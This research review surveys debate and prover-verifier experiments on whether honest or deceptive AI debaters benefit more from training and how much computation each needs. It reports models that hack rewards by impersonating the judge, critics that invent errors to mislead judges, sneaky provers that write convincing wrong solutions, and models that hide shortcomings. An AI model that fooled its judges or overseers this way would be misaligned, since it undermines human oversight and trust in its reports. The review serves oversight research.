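Experiments can partly answer whether honest or dishonest debaters gain more from practice. Several groups have optimised models to argue for both right and wrong answers under the same rules. They measured which side won, but almost never how much computation each side needed to win.

### What a direct test would need

In a direct test, researchers would take two copies of one model and train one to play honestly and the other to play dishonestly, with the same questions, number of steps and reward for winning. They would have to assign the sides according to what the model believes, because a copy that defends a wrong answer it thinks is right isn't lying.

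The judge could stay fixed or learn alongside the debaters. A fixed judge makes it easy to compare a debater before and after training, but the debaters can exploit its weaknesses for as long as training lasts. A judge that keeps learning can correct some of them. The two set-ups could favour different sides, so a thorough test would include both.

Each copy should also play against a frozen opponent. Debate is zero-sum, so the win rate doesn't change if both sides improve equally.

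Finally, the researchers would have to count tokens, including those in private reasoning, and compare them at the same win rate:

saving factor = tokens needed for a given win rate before training ÷ tokens needed for it after training

Suppose the honest copy wins 60% of its debates with 1,000 tokens before training and 80% with 1,000 tokens afterwards. It now wins more often, but it may still need almost as many tokens as before to win 60%. If it can win 60% with only 200 tokens, its saving factor is 5. If it still wins less than 60% with 900 tokens, the factor is barely above 1. The researchers would have to test each copy under several token limits to tell these cases apart.

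### More persuasive debaters without training

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared honest and dishonest debaters as both became more persuasive. The models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine.

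To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the draft most likely to convince the judge. In some versions, the debater also revised its argument after reading a critique. They then held a tournament among 20 debaters and rated each one separately on right and wrong answers, using the Elo scale from chess. On that scale,

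chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Models generally had higher ratings when they defended right answers, and this lead was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

When two copies of the same model debate, the judge's accuracy is the share of debates that the honest copy wins. With 16 drafts per argument, that share was 76% when a language model judged and 88% when people did. Among judges who saw only the question and the two answers, language models were right 48% of the time and people 60%.

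The honest side lost this advantage when there was no opponent. In a set-up called consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. Extra drafts then helped the wrong answers more, and the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had left the models good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so extra drafts could improve the deceptive arguments more.

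Neither result shows that any strategy came to need less computation. Writing 16 drafts takes about 16 times as much computation as writing one, so these debaters became more persuasive by using more computation at run time. If the honest side gains more from extra drafts, a speed penalty that allows only one draft would hurt the honest side more.

The honest debater also depended on the quote checker. Judges were less accurate when debaters could not quote the story, because the dishonest debater could more easily lie about what happened in it. Judges were much more accurate when debaters could use only quotes and no arguments of their own. Many real questions have no text to check claims against.

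*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) tested the same advantage using the models' own beliefs instead of right answers. It found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed. But arguing against their beliefs could lead them to produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments, so better arguments weren't always more persuasive. The extra elaboration may have taken more computation.

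### Debaters trained through self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, changed the model's weights, which is closer to amortization. They first trained a small model, Llama3-8B, to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself about stories, and they trained it to give speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. In each of two rounds, it argued both sides of 1,252 questions, so it practised defending right and wrong answers equally often. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that stayed fixed while the debaters trained.

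The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. When two copies of the fully trained model debated, the honest copy won four percentage points more often than before. So both sides had become much more persuasive, but the honest side had gained slightly more.

The judge's agreement with a lone consultant rose from 36% to 50%, but its accuracy did not clearly change. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time, so accuracy stays the same only if agreement rises equally for right and wrong answers. This result is milder than that of Khan and colleagues, who found that agreement rose more for wrong answers. One reason may be that Arnesen and colleagues had trained their judge not to agree with consultants too readily.

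Debate and consultancy training also produced different habits. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultants quoted about 70% less, though this figure varied a lot, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had not trained against, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of their habits probably exploited the original judge.

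Repetition takes very little thought and works equally well for true and false answers. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that debating an opponent discourages such habits, because an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one. On this view, debate changes which habits are worth learning, even if training makes every habit easier.

But their experiment provides little evidence about the most demanding part of honest play. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. They were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-round debates. The honest side seems to have won by presenting better evidence, and hardly ever by finding a flaw in its opponent's argument.

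### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) came closest to giving honest and dishonest roles equal training against a judge that also learns. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems in two roles, assigned at random with equal probability. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct, convincing solutions and the "sneaky" prover for wrong, convincing ones. In every round, they also retrained a smaller model, the verifier, to recognise which solutions from all the earlier rounds were correct.

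The helpful prover solved more problems, and people with limited time became better at recognising that its solutions were right. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people became worse at catching them. The verifier became harder to fool, probably partly because it had trained on sneaky solutions from earlier rounds. Practice in deception can therefore remain useful against a judge that doesn't learn, even when it no longer helps against one that does.

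Making the helpful prover's solutions easy to check also made it less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that a weaker model can check. The translator requires extra computation, but using two models would let researchers measure separately how much computation it takes to find an answer and how much it takes to defend it.

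### Debate training with stronger models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a much stronger model at Google DeepMind. A generator wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and a critic then argued that each one was wrong. Both were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and gave eight verdicts on each debate. The generator's reward was r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r.

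When the generator trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. With a critic, the generator did not learn to do this, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
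|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Impersonating the judge works the same way whatever the problem is, so a model can learn it as a single habit. When the team repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on known right answers did much worse on new problems, while the model trained to convince the judge lost less of its reward. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning correct mathematics, perhaps because a judge makes similar errors on every question while mathematical skills are more specific. This is the best experimental support so far for the idea that dishonest play consists of more reusable habits than honest play. However, the experiment tested how widely a habit applies, not whether it saves tokens.

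The critic can win honestly when the solution is wrong, but only by misleading the judge when the solution is right. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even though its usual prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words, which did not apply to the critic's private reasoning, stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

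The team also played each version of the generator and critic against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic seemed to improve only during the first quarter of training, and the generator until about 40% of the way through, so the critic may have had less to learn. It mainly pointed out skipped steps and quibbled with the wording of the problem, and it could reuse both methods in many debates.

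In a further test, the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers and then trained it as usual. It learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. But when they told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, it invented errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them. Honesty may therefore be the easier strategy for the generator but not for the critic.

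When the team froze the generator and rewarded the critic using the known answers, the critic learned reasonably well to classify solutions as right or wrong but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict. That fits the worry that training speeds up answering more than defending the answer, although the judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

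Other recent results agree only in part. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which the generator became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. They note that the model in that study could already solve most of the problems before training. These newer results confirm that an opponent can protect accuracy in debate training, but they also show that the critic can become the main source of dishonesty.

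It is also unclear whether training the critic is necessary. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting better critiques had no clear further effect. The problems may have been too easy for better critiques to matter, and the group could not rule out a small benefit.

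Their study came closest to controlling for computation. It compared debate with a single model that had as many thinking tokens as the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, while extra thinking did better on formal proofs. This comparison did not test honest debaters against dishonest ones.

The group had turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. They also noticed that, without it, an honest critic would often announce several flaws, retract them, and only then find a real one. By that point the judge had reason to distrust it. Cutting private reasoning may do less harm to a dishonest critic, since it doesn't need to find a real flaw.

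Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debates on code and logic problems without training the debaters. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the side the critic took in its opening statement. Later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt, much as the exchange of objections and replies contributed little in the story debates.

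### Why training on prover-estimator debate failed

Guan and Hou trained models to play prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. This could have made honest play easier to learn, but the models did not learn to play well. The paper's abstract describes players that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative strategies, though the detailed results mostly show that neither player learned much.

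The researchers used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and the same collection of reading questions as the earlier debate experiments. They trained the estimator on claims whose truth a larger model had checked, penalising the squared gap between its stated probability and the truth. In a sample debate, the trained 3-billion-parameter estimator still gave every claim a probability near 50%, even though it could read the story. The accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter estimator stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend.

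The smallest prover changed very little during training, and its average reward stayed mostly below zero. It also had few chances to learn because Guan and Hou updated it only every fifth iteration, or 20 times in a 100-iteration run. The larger provers' rewards stayed near zero. In the sample debate, the prover divided its claim into parts that had little to do with the original. The larger models that checked the final claims were also unreliable, so the reward was only weakly related to who was right.

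The learning signal failed here. If honesty had required too much computation, one would expect the estimator to do well with plenty of computation and badly with little, or the prover to start winning with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Guan and Hou did not test the first and did not measure the second. They also kept the debates short, which left little room to hide a flaw, and the players failed to learn even when nobody was trying to hide one.

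They blame the failure on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn from them, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. But they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. With the 8-billion-parameter model, 120 iterations took four days. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show whether an honest estimator would need little compute to run if training could produce one.

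### Whether confessing is the path of least resistance

Honesty might be easier to learn if a model had nothing to gain from a lie. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After GPT-5-Thinking answered a question, it wrote a separate confession reporting whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the original answer. The method assumes that admitting misbehaviour is an easier way to earn the confession's reward than covering it up.

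When the model had lied or left out its shortcomings in the original answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made its confessions modestly more honest. The evidence for the assumption was strongest for serious misbehaviour. The model did not always confess, and it could not confess to mistakes it hadn't noticed.

The assumption is plausible as a claim about computation. The model has just produced its answer, so to confess it may only have to report what it did, while a cover-up needs an alternative account that the grader will believe. But the results measure how often the model confessed, not how many tokens a confession or a cover-up took. Debate also lacks the incentive to confess, because a debater who admits that its answer is wrong usually loses.

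### Winning more often and winning more cheaply

These experiments differ in which side gained more, and none compares the run-time cost of honest and dishonest play before and after training.

| Experiment | What the researchers optimised | Who gained more | Was run-time cost measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Choice of drafts, both sides | Honest side | No |
| Khan and colleagues, lone consultant | Choice of drafts, both sides | Dishonest side | No |
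| Arnesen and colleagues, debate | Weights, both sides | Honest side, slightly | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues, lone consultant | Weights, both sides | Neither | No |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Weights, both provers and the verifier | Both improved; the verifier kept up but people did not | Not among the main findings |
| Kenton and colleagues | Weights, generator and critic | Critic without a word limit; more balanced with one | No |
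| Arcadia Alignment | Choice of solutions, critiques and rebuttals | No clear gain from better critiques | Total tokens only |
| Guan and Hou | Weights, prover and estimator | Neither learned reliably | Not by role |
| Joglekar and colleagues | Weights, for honest confessions | Honest confessions, modestly | Not for confession against cover-up |

The honest side did best when it had an opponent and evidence that the judge could check, and the dishonest side when it argued alone or could exploit a known weakness of the judge, such as a preference for long answers. The same kind of model could win in either role, so the rules and the judge probably matter more than any general advantage of truth or falsehood.

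A debater's win rate could rise while its token use either rises or falls. Suppose an honest debater wins 60% of its debates, using 300 tokens in each. Training raises its win rate to 70%, but it now reasons privately for longer and uses 600 tokens. With a speed penalty of 0.001 points per token, its average reward falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If training had kept the win rate at 60% and cut token use to 100, the reward would have risen to 0.5. Judged by win rate alone, the first result would look like an improvement and the second like no change.

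Limits on visible words don't solve this problem. Khan and colleagues kept arguments between 70 and 150 words, but the debaters also wrote private notes and many discarded drafts. Two arguments of equal length can therefore have taken very different amounts of computation, and a liar and an honest debater could differ most in the notes and drafts the judge never sees.
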